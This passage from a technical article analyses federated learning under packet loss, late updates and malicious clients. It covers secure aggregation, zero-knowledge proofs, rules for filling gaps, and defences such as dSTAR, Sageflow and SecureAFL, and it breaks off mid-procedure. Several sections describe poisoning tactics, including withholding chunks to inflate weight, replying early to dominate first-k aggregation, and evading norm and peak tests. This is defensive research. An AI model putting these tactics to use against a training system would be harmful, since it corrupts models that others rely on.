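| Conflicting signed commitments | One key signed two different updates for the same round | Whether the client meant to deceive, or whether either update is harmful | Keep both lists as evidence, use neither update and investigate |

When a chunk fails its hash, the MAC helps locate the fault. If the MAC fails too, something changed the chunk after it left the client, and a fresh copy will normally fix the problem. If the MAC is valid, the client sent bytes that do not match its own list of hashes. The client could be lying, but a failing memory card would cause the same mismatch.

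A complete update with valid hashes is the one the client's software produced. It could still be harmful, because a poisoned update can also be complete and have valid hashes. An outlier that passes these checks isn't necessarily malicious either, since a client with rare data or a broken sensor will also send a complete, correctly signed outlier.

Conflicting commitments are the strongest evidence in the table, because a bad network connection cannot produce a valid signature. But an honest client could still produce them if its app crashes after sending its list, restarts and trains again. Training usually involves some randomness, so the second update differs from the first, and the client signs a new list. The app can avoid this by saving the update and its list before sending anything. An operator whose app lacks this safeguard should be slow to punish the first conflict.

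Some designs treat a client's failure to respond as evidence that it is malicious. In Chakraborty and Boudguiga's scheme, the clients elect a leader to combine their updates. If the leader does not respond within a time limit, the others add it to the list of malicious clients, alongside those whose proofs failed. Replacing the leader is reasonable because training cannot continue without one, but the timeout does not justify labelling it malicious, since a lost connection would have the same effect.

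### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the poisoning tests, but the delivery check still works if the client hashes the masked data it sends. The client should not publish a plain hash of the unmasked update, because a server that guessed the update could use the hash to confirm the guess.

In the masking scheme that Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, build on, pairs of clients agree on random masks. One client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. The first and second share the mask 3, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 2. They send

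$$5+3+4=12,\qquad 7-3+2=6,\qquad 9-4-2=3,$$

and the masks cancel in the total of 21. If the third client disconnects before sending, the server is left with 18 instead of the correct 12. The extra 6 comes from the two masks that the missing client would have cancelled.

Secret sharing lets the server remove a missing client's masks. Before anyone uploads, each client splits the random seeds that generate its masks into shares and distributes them to other clients. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree $t-1$, and each share is another point on the curve. Any $t$ shares recover the secret, while $t-1$ reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients can therefore give the server enough shares to rebuild the missing client's masks and subtract them.

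Each client also adds a private mask, and for clients that did upload, the survivors release shares of that mask instead. They must never release both kinds of shares for the same client, because the server could then read that client's update. So once the server has declared a client missing, it cannot use that client's masked update, even if the update arrives intact a minute later.

Shamir's scheme can also cope with wrong shares. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, use the fact that a server can rebuild a secret from $n$ shares, of which $q$ are wrong and $e$ are missing, as long as

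$$2q + e < n - t + 1 .$$

With $n = 20$ and $t = 7$, the server can tolerate either thirteen missing shares or six wrong ones. A wrong share uses up as much redundancy as two missing ones because the server can detect which shares are missing but has to work out which are wrong.

### Proving that a hidden update is valid

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show the server that its hidden update meets a public condition, usually a norm limit, without revealing anything else about the update. In *RoFL* (2021), the client commits to every parameter separately and proves that each is within an allowed range. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains that these commitments have the form $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $w$ is the parameter and $r$ is a random number that hides it. The client cannot later claim a different value, and the server can combine commitments without opening them.

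All those commitments take up space. According to Bell and colleagues, *RoFL* needs 51 MB for an update of 262,000 parameters, about 48 times the size of the unprotected update. ACORN commits to the whole vector in 256 bits and needs about 1 MB for an update of that size with 1,000 clients.

EIFFeL can enforce any check that an arithmetic circuit can express, including tests more elaborate than a norm limit. The client splits both its update and its proof into shares, and the other clients verify the shares under the server's supervision. This flexibility requires a lot of traffic. Bell and colleagues report 94 MB per client for just 10,000 parameters and 100 clients. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 11.2-million-parameter model would need about 105 GB per client.

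Proofs also take time, which can turn honest clients into stragglers. With ACORN, a standard laptop needs just under 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters. At the same rate, 11.2 million would take about an hour, and a cheap phone would need longer. The proofs only enforce a norm limit, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that sustained backdoor attacks on rare inputs still work under such a limit.

Some researchers also disagree about privacy. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Armadillo* that the usual technique for proving privacy fails when clients must also prove their inputs valid, so neither *RoFL* nor the basic version of ACORN is provably private against a malicious server. Bell and colleagues say the full version of their ACORN paper contains such a proof. Armadillo itself guarantees privacy only against a server that follows the protocol.

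### Disconnecting during a proof

Whether a client that disconnects during a proof counts as a cheat depends on the protocol.

In Armadillo, an ordinary client sends its encrypted update, its proof and shares of a short key in a single message, so losing the connection afterwards has no effect. The server ignores clients that send nothing and removes those whose proofs fail. A small committee of helper clients then adds up the key shares, which lets the server decrypt the sum of the updates. If some helpers disconnect, the server can rebuild the result from the others, as long as missing and malicious helpers together make up less than a third of the committee.

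A malicious helper cannot frame an honest client either. A helper that complains about a bad share must reveal the share it decrypted. The server re-encrypts that share with the helper's public key and compares the result with the message it forwarded. If the two differ, the complaint is false.

EIFFeL is much harsher on bad connections. Clients check each other's proofs and publish short summaries of the results, and the server marks any client that withholds some of these summaries as malicious. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this "malicious message dropout". A phone that loses its connection in a tunnel at this point gets the same label as one that sent a malformed update, and the server leaves its update out of the sum even if it was valid. The paper proves that EIFFeL accepts every honest client's update, but it defines an honest client as one that follows the protocol correctly,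 which here includes staying connected.

A client can appeal by showing that its own proof passed. If the appeal succeeds, all the clients conclude that the server has cheated, and they abort. Read literally, this means that a client with a valid update could lose its connection, reconnect, appeal and halt the whole round. An attacker could do the same on purpose.

ACORN-detect, the basic version of ACORN, detects misbehaviour without identifying the culprit. Its last check is a joint proof that the clients' masking keys add up correctly. In the simplified form that Bell and colleagues present, the server adds up a response from every participating client, so if one response is missing, the check fails and the server aborts. The silent client escapes suspicion, but everyone else's work is wasted, and a malicious client could do this repeatedly while appearing to have a poor connection.

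A stronger version, ACORN-robust, identifies cheating clients and excludes them. It guarantees a result if fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ clients cheat and at most $(\delta-\alpha)n$ others drop out, where $\delta$ is the total fraction of clients it can lose. With 1,000 clients, $\delta = 0.33$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it can tolerate 230 honest dropouts. But Ma and colleagues count more than ten exchanges between server and clients at that size, compared with three in Armadillo. If 2% of the remaining clients disconnected in each exchange, about 18% would be gone after ten.

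An operator who uses any of these protocols should log missing responses separately from failed proofs, and note the stage at which each response went missing. EIFFeL's list of malicious clients applies to a single round, so a wrong entry loses only one update. If the operator copied that entry into a permanent reputation score, a lost connection would be recorded as an attack.

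## Using updates that arrive incomplete or distorted

When the deadline passes, the server may hold some updates that its delivery check has marked as incomplete. The chunks that did arrive are intact, because their hashes match, so the server only has to decide what to do about the gaps. It can:

- discard the whole update;
- write zeros into the gaps (zero-filling);
- copy the missing values from the client's last update;
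- write zeros and multiply the rest by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction lost;
- average each parameter over the clients that delivered it.

### What each choice does to the average

A rule for handling missing chunks is unbiased if its expected result equals what the server would have computed with every chunk present. Suppose a client's true value for one parameter is $x$, and the network loses each chunk independently with probability $p$. A server that replaces missing chunks with zeros holds $x$ with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is $(1-p)x$ and the variance is $p(1-p)x^2$. Dividing the held value by $1-p$ corrects the expected value but increases the variance.

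| Rule | Expected value | Variance | Typical norm, relative to the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-fill | $(1-p)x$ | $p(1-p)x^2$ | $\sqrt{1-p}$ |
| Copy from last update | $(1-p)x + py$ | $p(1-p)(x-y)^2$ | About 1 |
| Rescale by $1/(1-p)$ | $x$ | $\frac{p}{1-p}x^2$ | $1/\sqrt{1-p}$ |

At 40% loss, a zero-filled update has 77% of its full length and a rescaled one has 129%. An operator who also uses a norm limit should rescale updates before applying it. If the limit came first, a client could deliver a tenth of its chunks, make them as large as the limit allows, and have the server multiply them by ten. Rescaling first does mean that the server clips more honest updates.

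Copying missing chunks from a client's last update works well if its updates change slowly, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier update to copy. Copying also lets a malicious client poison some chunks in one round and withhold the same chunks in later rounds, so that the server keeps inserting the poisoned values.

Averaging over the clients that delivered a parameter is unbiased if all clients have the same loss rate. Given that $m$ of $K$ clients delivered it, every group of $m$ is equally likely, so the expected average is the average over all $K$, even when their data differ. (The server leaves the parameter unchanged if nobody delivered it.) The variance that the losses add to the combined value is roughly

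$$\frac{p}{(1-p)K}\,\overline{x^2}\ \text{ with rescaling},\qquad \frac{p}{(1-p)K}\,s^2\ \text{ with averaging over deliverers},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the clients' squared values and $s^2$ is the variance between clients. The second is smaller unless the clients' values average to zero. If twenty clients all propose 1 and the network loses 40% of chunks, rescaling gives 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, while averaging over deliverers gives exactly 1.

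Discarding incomplete updates doesn't distort any values, but it gives clients with unstable connections less influence on the model. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 for client A, whose updates always arrive, and 10 for client B, whose updates arrive half the time. Each update moves the parameter towards that client's best value in proportion to the distance. The server averages whatever arrives, so the parameter settles around 2.5 instead of 5. *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (2024) uses a similar quadratic example to prove that FedAvg misses the best model when uploads fail at random and clients have different data.

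When clients have unequal loss rates, zero-filling and averaging over only the clients that delivered are biased in the same direction. Rescaling avoids this bias if the server uses each client's own loss rate $p_k$. *Federated Learning with Packet Losses* does this with an algorithm called UPGA-PL, which adds a corrected update to the old model instead of averaging the received models. In its experiments, UPGA-PL beat other methods for lossy channels by more than five percentage points and matched FedAvg on a perfect network in under 150 rounds.

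### How much the gaps cost

When all machines draw on similar data, even large message losses do little harm. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (Weintraub, Banner and Orda, 2025) describes training the language model Llama 2 7B on 64 accelerators for 5,000 steps while randomly dropping parts of the messages between them. At 10% message loss, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.77% on the training data. The paper summarises this as a rise of at most 0.8% and, in its discussion, applies that figure to validation data, but its results table shows a 1.17% rise in validation perplexity. At 40% message loss, that rise was 6.65%.

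Their rule averages whichever gradients arrive, and their proof that this is unbiased assumes that every machine's gradient has the same expected value. This assumption is reasonable in a data centre but not for phones or hospitals. According to their pseudocode, the simulation replaced each lost gradient with an earlier one, so the experiment partly tested this substitution.

*Partially-Observable Transmission Control for UAV-Enabled Federated Learning in IoT Networks* used a drone simulation to compare training on similar and dissimilar data. Twenty sensors trained an image classifier, each sending its update in 37,247 packets, and the drone replaced missing packets with zeros without rescaling. When the sensors had similar data, every transmission policy reached about 59% accuracy. The worst policy took 80 rounds to reach 55% and the best took 45, as one would expect if zero-filling mainly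 shortens each step.

When the sensors had very different data, accuracy fell from about 60% over perfect links to 50% when 90% of packets arrived, 38% when 49% arrived and 28% when 39% arrived. Under the worst policy, delivery ranged from 10% to 57% among the five sensors listed, so the best-connected of these had nearly six times the influence of the worst-connected. This imbalance probably explains part of the drop in accuracy, but shorter steps must also contribute.

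Excluding clients with slow connections can be worse than accepting incomplete updates from them. In *Loss Tolerant Federated Learning*, Zhou, Fang and Hui (2021) examined American mobile broadband records and found that 24% of users had upload speeds below 2 Mbps, which was then the default minimum for taking part on the OpenMined platform. On synthetic data, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 83.5% when every client was eligible to 62.6% when only 70% were.

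Their alternative, ThrowRightAway, lets every client take part. Each client reports whether its connection meets a standard. The server asks clients with good connections to resend lost packets. For the others, it replaces the missing values with zeros and rescales the update. Zhou and colleagues combined this with q-FedAvg, a variant of FedAvg that gives more weight to clients on which the model performs poorly. When clients with poor connections lost 10% of their packets, average accuracy across clients was 61.6%, compared with 55.0% when the server excluded them. At 50% loss, accuracy fell to 51.0%, which was worse than excluding them.

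The correction needs some care. As printed, the formula adds the average of the $n$ complete updates to the rescaled average of the $m$ incomplete ones, which gives twice the intended result. A version that matches the stated aim is

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i + \frac{1}{1-r}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat W_j\Big),$$

where $r$ is the loss rate and $\hat W_j$ is a zero-filled contribution. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that ThrowRightAway does not improve plain FedAvg.

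The larger security weakness is that the server relies on clients' own reports about their connections. A malicious client can claim a poor connection and never have to resend anything. If it delivers every packet while the server applies a single loss rate of 50% to the whole group, its update counts double.

A server that accepts only complete updates may receive none. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2026), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, simulated 20 devices that sent whole models to their neighbours in 1,400-byte packets and never resent lost packets. Their model for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, fills about 800 packets. At 10% packet loss, the chance that all of them arrive is about $10^{-37}$. Under a version of FedAvg that discarded incomplete models, each device therefore trained alone, and accuracy was 29.7% at every loss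 rate.

Their own method, DFL-AA, fills the gaps with the receiver's own values, which reduces a neighbour's influence in proportion to the fraction lost. It compensates by giving neighbour $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{1}{\hat q_j}\,e^{-\text{age}_j/\tau},$$

where $\hat q_j$ is a running estimate of the fraction of packets that arrive from $j$, and the second factor discounts old models. DFL-AA reached 74.9% on EMNIST at 10% loss and 73.2% at 50%.

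I doubt that the correction for lost packets explains most of this.

In the main tests, every link had the same loss rate. With four up-to-date neighbours and 10% loss, the formula raises each neighbour's influence only from 18.0% to 18.4%. Yet at that loss rate, DFL-AA led the next-best method by nearly nine points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The discount for old models, or some other difference between the methods, probably contributes more to that lead than the small increase in influence does.

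Occasional failures of whole uploads also seem to do little harm. *Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023) trained a weed detector across three farm sites and made one site at a time fail at random. Failed uploads reduced accuracy by less than 4%. Failed downloads did more harm, probably because the site kept training an outdated model. The evidence is weak because there were only three sites, and the result depended on which site failed, since one had about ten times as much data as another.

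### When attackers have the better connections

None of these tests of lost packets included malicious clients. An attacker can use a fast, reliable connection, so the losses may fall only on honest clients. Suppose sixteen of twenty clients are honest and four are malicious, and the server combines each parameter over the clients that delivered it. If honest clients lose 40% of their chunks and attackers lose none, a parameter has on average 9.6 honest values and four malicious ones. The attackers' share rises from 20% to

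$$\frac{4}{4 + 16(1-0.4)} \approx 29\%.$$

By chance, some chunks arrive from far fewer honest clients than average, and the attackers can then control the median for every parameter in those chunks.

| Honest chunks lost | Honest values per parameter, on average | Attackers' share | Parameters where attackers supply at least half the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 20% | None |
| 20% | 12.8 | 24% | 0.0003% |
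| 40% | 9.6 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 6.4 | 38% | 17% |
| 75% | 4 | 50% | 63% |

With a half-percent chance per chunk and 45 chunks per update, the attackers control one whole chunk of about 250,000 parameters every four or five rounds on average. A trimmed mean can fail with fewer values missing. If it discards 25% of the values from each end, it removes five per end when all 20 arrive but only three when 14 arrive, so one of the four malicious values can survive.

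Discarding incomplete updates increases the attackers' share even further. If honest clients lose 2% of their chunks and cannot resend them, about 40% of those clients deliver all 45 chunks. That leaves an average of 6.4 honest updates and four malicious ones, so attackers supply 38% of the complete updates. At 40% loss, practically every complete update comes from an attacker.

The operator can protect the median by requiring a minimum number of values. If there are at most $f$ attackers, the server updates a parameter only when at least $2f+1$ clients (nine here) delivered it, so honest values are always in the majority. At 40% loss, this rule freezes 0.5% of the parameters if the attackers deliver everything. They could raise that to 28% by withholding their own chunks, but this would only slow the training.

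Zero-filling before taking the median keeps the attackers' share at 20% but fails in a different way, because the added zeros can pull the median down to 0. Suppose the honest clients propose values near 1 and the attackers send −50. If six honest values are missing, the sorted list contains four values of −50, six zeros and ten values near 1, so the median is about 0.5. If a seventh is missing, the median is 0. At 40% loss, at least seven honest values are missing for 47% of the parameters. If the four attackers had sent honest values instead, the median would be 0 for only 2% of them.

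At 75% loss, the median with missing values counted as zero is almost always 0, so the model stops learning, but attackers cannot steer it. At the same loss rate, taking the mean or median over only the clients whose updates arrive keeps the model changing, but attackers are much more likely to control the direction.

### Clients that choose which chunks go missing

The corrections for lost chunks assume that whether a chunk arrives does not depend on its contents. Let $b$ be 1 if a chunk with contents $x$ arrives and 0 if it is lost, which happens with probability $p$. Under this assumption, rescaling is unbiased because $\mathbb{E}[b\,x/(1-p)] = x$. The equality does not hold if the client chooses which chunks go missing.

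Withholding chunks can give a malicious client extra weight for the chunks it does send, and makes it look like a client with a poor connection in the server log. It doesn't let the client send any new values, since a malicious client can already send whatever it likes. The extra weight can be large under Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya's formula, which they did not design for attackers. A neighbour that has long delivered only 10% of its packets has an estimated delivery rate of about 0.1. If it then sends one complete model, the estimate rises only to 0.145, and the model gets a weight of 6.9. Next to three neighbours with perfect links, that model makes up 63% of the receiver's new model instead of 20%. Capping the weight at 2 would reduce this to 33%, but would under-represent honest neighbours with very poor links.

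Honest clients can also lose some parts of an update more often than others. If clients send their chunks in file order, a slow client that runs out of time always loses the end of the file, which usually holds the model's last layers. No scaling factor can recover those missing layers. Sending the chunks in a new random order for each client and round solves the problem, because the chunks that arrive before the deadline are then a random sample of the update.

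A malicious client can still skip chunks when the order is random, but over TCP the server can ignore everything after the first gap, because an honest upload that breaks off always contains every chunk in the agreed order up to the point where it stopped. The client can still have some influence by choosing when to stop, but it can no longer pick individual chunks. The server should reveal the order only after receiving the client's signed list of chunk hashes. Otherwise, the client could put its poisoned values in whichever chunks come first.

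Over UDP, an honest upload can have gaps anywhere, so this rule would throw away too much. The random rotation in *EDEN* keeps the estimate unbiased even if someone chooses packets to drop by their position, as long as that person cannot see the contents. A jammer facing encrypted traffic fits this condition quite well, but a malicious client does not, because it knows both the update and the random seed for the rotation. Against such a client, an operator using UDP has to rely on requests for missing chunks and a cap on the correction.

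### Noise that accumulates between peers

Noise can distort every value in a model without leaving any gaps for the server to find. In the ring of peers that Sinha and colleagues simulated, where noise builds up from hop to hop, averaging many received models cancels more of it but risks including attackers. If a peer averages $q$ models, the noise variance per parameter settles at about

$$v \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\,\eta h},$$

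where $\sigma$ is the noise that one link adds, and $\eta$ and $h$ are again the step size and the curvature of the loss. With their settings, a peer that always picks a single model would have noise of about 0.16 per parameter after 500 rounds, sixteen times what one link adds. Averaging 33 models reduces it to about 0.03.

A peer that chooses models by their error on its own data does not keep the hidden attackers out, because the attackers' averaged models are less noisy than the honest ones and the one parameter they alter hardly affects the error.

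FedSharp therefore tests the shape of each model as well as its error before averaging. It works in five steps:

1. Each peer collects the latest models from the 66 peers before it in the ring. This is twice the maximum number of attackers, so at least 33 of the models are honest.
2. The peak test described earlier removes models that differ from the coordinate-wise median by one isolated spike.
3. The peer measures the error of each remaining model on a batch of its own data and keeps the best 33. This removes random vectors, which pass the peak test but predict badly.
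4. It averages the models it has kept.
5. It trains the average on its own data with two additional terms in the loss. One penalises steep gradients, so that the remaining noise does less harm, and the other keeps the model from drifting too far from the average.

With 33 of the 100 peers malicious, hidden attackers contributed only about 2% of the averaged models. Accuracy on MNIST under this attack was 94.9% with similar data and 93.8% with dissimilar data, and even the worst honest peer reached 94.7% and 93.3%. On CIFAR-10, across both kinds of attack and data, FedSharp scored between 32.8% and 48.8%, compared with 10.0% to 30.5% for Basil, which picks one model by its error. (Guessing would give 10%.)

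Basil did better on CIFAR-10 against hidden attackers than against attackers sending random vectors, because the hidden attackers' cleaner models filtered out some of the noise. A version of Basil in which peers share 5% of their data reached 31.6% in the hardest hidden-attack test, close to FedSharp's 33.0%. Sinha and colleagues note that one run cannot establish a difference this small.

The comparison also favours FedSharp in ways unrelated to its defences. FedSharp's peers received models from 66 others and trained for five steps per turn, while Basil's peers received ten models and trained for one step. The comparison also covered only two kinds of attack. If noise is ignored, an attacker could pass the peak test by spreading a shift evenly over about 630 of the MNIST network's roughly 90,000 parameters, though the resulting model would still have to rank well on error.

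The ring arrangement is vulnerable when attackers sit next to each other. Sinha and colleagues placed the 33 attackers at random, so a peer would typically have about 22 of them among its 66 predecessors. If all 33 were adjacent, they would make up exactly half the predecessors of 34 honest peers. The median of the altered parameter would then lie midway between the honest and malicious values, so every model would show a spike and fail the peak test. When no model passes, the algorithm keeps them all, and the ranking by error would tend to choose the attackers. Sinha and colleagues point out that collecting one more model, 67 in total, guarantees an honest majority.

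Missing models are also a problem, because a peer runs the peak test only when it has received a model from each of its 66 predecessors. Read literally, the algorithm never applies the test if one predecessor has sent nothing since training began. A single silent peer, whether malicious or offline, would therefore disable the test for the next 66 peers, and two on opposite sides of the ring would disable it for everyone. The simulation did not cover this case, because its links added noise to models but never lost one.

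## Handling late updates when some clients may be malicious

An update that misses the deadline may still arrive a minute later, complete and with matching hashes, but the client computed it on a version of the model that the server has since replaced. That staleness alone can change the update's length and direction enough for it to fail a poisoning test.

### Why an honest late update can look hostile

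Take a model with a single parameter $w$ and the loss $w^2/2$. The gradient is then $w$ itself, and a training step of size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta$. A gradient that is $\tau$ steps old is therefore

$$g_{t-\tau} = \frac{g_t}{(1-\eta)^{\tau}} .$$

With a step size of 0.1, a gradient ten steps old is 2.9 times as long as a fresh one. With a step size of 1.5, each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. A gradient one step old is then twice as long as a fresh one and points the opposite way, which is what a sign-flipping attacker would send.

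Real models can show both effects at once because their loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and two parameters have curvatures of 1 and 15. At each step, the first parameter's gradient shrinks by a tenth, while the second parameter overshoots, so its gradient changes sign and halves. If the current gradient is $(1, 1)$, the previous one was $(1.11, -2)$, and the cosine similarity between them is −0.27. Because this is negative, *FLTrust*, which would compute its reference on the current model, would give no weight to an honest client that was one version late.

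The server can remove the mismatch by computing its reference on the model version the client started from. To do this, it has to store old versions, and ten versions of the 45 MB model take up 450 MB. It also has to look up in its own log which version it sent each client, so a client cannot mislead it by claiming a different one.

An update can be correct for the model version it was computed from and still harm the current model. Suppose training uses gradient descent on the loss $w^2/2$, and $w$ is now 1. With a step size of 0.1, applying the gradient from ten steps ago moves $w$ to 0.71, closer to the minimum at 0. With a step size of 1.5, applying the gradient from just one step ago moves $w$ to 4. If every gradient is ten versions old, training on this loss diverges once the step size exceeds about 0.15, even with no attacker. A server can therefore have a good reason to leave out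 a late update from an honest client.

Differences in clients' data make the comparison harder still. Kang and Li (2024) point out in *AsyncFilter* that asynchronous updates vary because clients hold different data and start from different versions of the model. Both kinds of variation are mixed together in the updates that a server checks for outliers.

### Waiting, or taking the first replies

Waiting for every client avoids staleness but takes time. If reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, the last of twenty replies arrives after 3.6 minutes on average and the tenth after 40 seconds. A client that has lost its connection may never reply.

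Many systems therefore combine the first $k$ replies and drop the rest. Suppose four of the twenty clients are malicious and $k = 10$. If all clients are equally fast, the first ten replies include two attackers on average, and all four in only about 4% of rounds. But a malicious client can skip training and reply at once. If all four do this, they supply 40% of the updates in every round instead of an average of 20%. Krum tolerates eight Byzantine clients among twenty updates but only three among ten, so its guarantee no longer holds. With $k = 8$, the attackers supply half the updates and can control the median as well. *dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock) observes that an honest worker's reply time has no upper limit, so attackers can always be among the fastest $k$.

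Dropping late replies is risky even if attackers reply no faster than honest clients. In *Sageflow*, Park, Han and colleagues selected twenty devices per round, four of them malicious, and delayed each reply by zero, one or two rounds at random. On average, fewer than seven of the twenty replies arrive on time, and in about 4% of rounds attackers happen to supply at least half of the on-time replies. The server combined models with RFA, a robust rule based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the models). Accuracy on MNIST was 96.2% when the server waited for every reply, but 10.0%, no better than guessing, when it ignored late ones.

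The attackers in that test sent a copy of the model multiplied by −0.1, so they could wipe out the model in a single round if they held half the votes. Ignoring late models still gave 97.4% against label flipping, which does far less damage per round.

### Counting only replies that pass a check

*dSTAR* keeps the speed of the first-$k$ rule but counts only gradients that pass a test on data held by the server:

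1. In the first iteration, the server waits for all workers and takes the coordinate-wise median of their gradients. It also computes its own gradient on a private validation set, then records how far the median lies from it and how well the two align.
2. In each later iteration, it computes a new validation gradient on the current model.
3. It accepts an arriving gradient if that gradient is at least as close to the validation gradient, and at least as well aligned with it, as the first median was.
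4. It stops after accepting $k$ gradients, or once everyone has replied, and averages the ones it accepted.

The server drops any gradient that arrives after the iteration has ended, so every gradient it tests was computed on the current model. Staleness therefore cannot cause a false alarm, but dropping late gradients also means that the server rarely uses those from slow honest workers.

Yan and colleagues tested the method with 25 workers, 35% of them malicious, and $k = 8$. The attackers replied about 200 times faster than honest workers, so in more than 80% of iterations the first eight replies would all have come from attackers. On CIFAR-10, *dSTAR* reached 91.1% accuracy under one attack and 91.6% under another. CGE, a rule that keeps the shortest gradients, reached 93.5% under one and 41.3% under the other. (The paper's text and table disagree about which attack was which.)

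Without attackers, *dSTAR* reached 91.2%, about three points below plain averaging. Some of that gap comes from dropping late gradients and some may come from rejecting honest ones, but Yan and colleagues did not count how many were dropped or wrongly rejected. The threshold could be quite strict, because a median over 25 workers is much less noisy than any single gradient, and a typical honest gradient may therefore lie further from the validation gradient than the median did. If fewer than $k$ gradients pass, the server waits for every worker.

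The workers in these tests also held random samples of the same data, so leaving out the slow ones lost little information. The loss would be larger in a federation where slow clients hold unusual data.

### Accepting late models with less weight

A server can still learn from slow clients by accepting their late updates and giving them less weight. One common discount divides an update's weight by $(\tau+1)^{\lambda}$, where $\tau$ is the update's staleness in model versions and the operator chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, an update ten versions old gets an eleventh of the normal weight. An attacker could multiply a late update by eleven to cancel this, so the server should apply any norm limit before the discount. Even then, the discount only weakens a late malicious update, and it weakens an equally late honest update by the same factor.

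*Sageflow* combines a discount with two tests on public data. Clients send whole models, and the server works at fixed intervals:

1. It gathers the models that have arrived since the last interval and groups them by the version they started from.
2. It runs each model on the public data and measures the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_q P_q \log P_q$, where $P_q$ is the probability the model gives to class $q$. It removes models whose average entropy is above a threshold.
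3. Within each group, it averages the remaining models, weighting each by its number of training examples divided by a power of its loss on the public data.
4. It averages the groups, discounting the older ones, and mixes the result with the current model.

The entropy filter removes models whose predictions are close to uniform across classes. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has an entropy of 2.3, while one that puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. A model trained on flipped labels can pass this filter by making wrong predictions with high confidence, but it then gets little weight because its loss is high. Park and colleagues show that each test misses the attack that the other catches.

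*Sageflow* uses loss to weight a late model only against others that started from the same version, so having a higher loss than fresher models does not reduce its weight. However, it applies the same entropy threshold to every version. Honest models make less confident predictions early in training, so one that arrives very late could fail the entropy filter because it started from an old version.

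With both late clients and attackers, *Sageflow* reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST and 63.8% on CIFAR-10 under the reversed-model attack. The best alternative reached 53.0% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the two tests with RFA within each staleness group gave 95.8% on MNIST but only 10.0% on CIFAR-10. Each group held only about seven models, so attackers could outnumber honest clients. The entropy filter does not need an honest majority because it is applied to each model separately.

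*Sageflow*, like *FLTrust*, needs server data that resemble the clients' own. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the server held 2% of the original training set, about 1,200 images for MNIST, while each client held about 590. The delays were random in every round, so no client was persistently late. They measured the model's accuracy and the backdoors' success, but did not report how often the filter removed honest late models.

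*AsyncFilter* also accounts for staleness but needs no data on the server. It predicts what updates at each staleness level should look like, scores each client by its deviation from the prediction, and sorts the scores into three clusters to separate poisoned updates from honest ones with unusual data. Kang and Li report accuracy gains of up to 7%, 20%, 16% and 39% on four image datasets. However, sorting into three clusters always yields a most suspicious cluster, so a server that always rejects that cluster will reject honest clients even when none are malicious.

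### Judging updates one at a time

A fully asynchronous server changes the model as soon as any update arrives, so it never waits for slow clients. But it also never has a set of updates to compare, which the median and Krum both need. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) describes protecting training from Byzantine failures as a particular difficulty of asynchronous systems.

Four earlier defences deal with this in different ways. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The tests used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and updates up to ten model versions old. The last two columns show how often the finished model misclassified test images.

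| Defence | What the server does | What it compares a late update with | Error, no attack | Error, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applies every update | Nothing | 12% | 90% |
| Kardam (2018) | Limits how fast gradients may change as the model changes | Earlier gradients, allowing for how far the model has moved | 17% | 90% |
| Zeno++ (2020) | Requires agreement with a gradient from trusted data | A gradient on the current or a recent model | 17% | 33% |
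| AFLGuard (2022) | Limits the distance from its own update on trusted data | An update on the current or a recent model | 22% | 35% |
| Buffered asynchronous SGD (2023) | Averages updates within buffers, then takes a median across buffers | Other clients' updates, whatever their age | 14% | 90% |

The two methods with trusted data held up best against the adaptive attack, but they raised the error when there was no attack. They may have rejected or weakened honest updates, though the comparison does not include a count of these.

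Allowing for lateness also helps attackers, as AFLGuard's rule illustrates. The rule accepts an update $g$ if $\|g - g_s\| \le \lambda \|g_s\|$, where $g_s$ is the server's own update and $\lambda$ is now a tolerance. The honest gradient that was 2.9 times the normal length lies 1.9 times the normal length away from $g_s$, so the operator needs $\lambda \ge 1.9$ to accept it. With $\lambda = 1.9$, the server also accepts an update that points directly opposite to $g_s$ and has 90% of the normal length.

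Buffering brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training was meant to avoid, because the server updates the model only when every buffer holds at least one client update. If each client is assigned to a fixed buffer, an attacker can corrupt at most one buffer, so with twelve attackers the server needs 25 buffers to keep a majority clean. With 51 clients, each buffer then serves only two or three, and if all the clients of one buffer go offline, training stops until they return or the server reassigns clients.

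*Sageflow* did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. Gao and colleagues measured 14% error without an attack but 90% under the adaptive attack. They gave the server 100 trusted images instead of 1,200, used stronger attacks and processed updates one at a time. When a group contains only one model, *Sageflow*'s loss weight is always 1, however high the loss, so that part of the defence has no effect. Its published results are therefore not a reliable guide to how it would perform in a fully asynchronous system.

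### Comparing a client with its own past

*SecureAFL*, published in 2026, needs no trusted data because it compares each client with its own previous update. It handles an arriving update as follows:

1. The server looks up the client's previous update and the model versions on which the client computed both updates.
2. It divides the change in the update by the change in the model:
$$\lambda_i = \frac{\|g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}\|}{\|w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}\|} .$$
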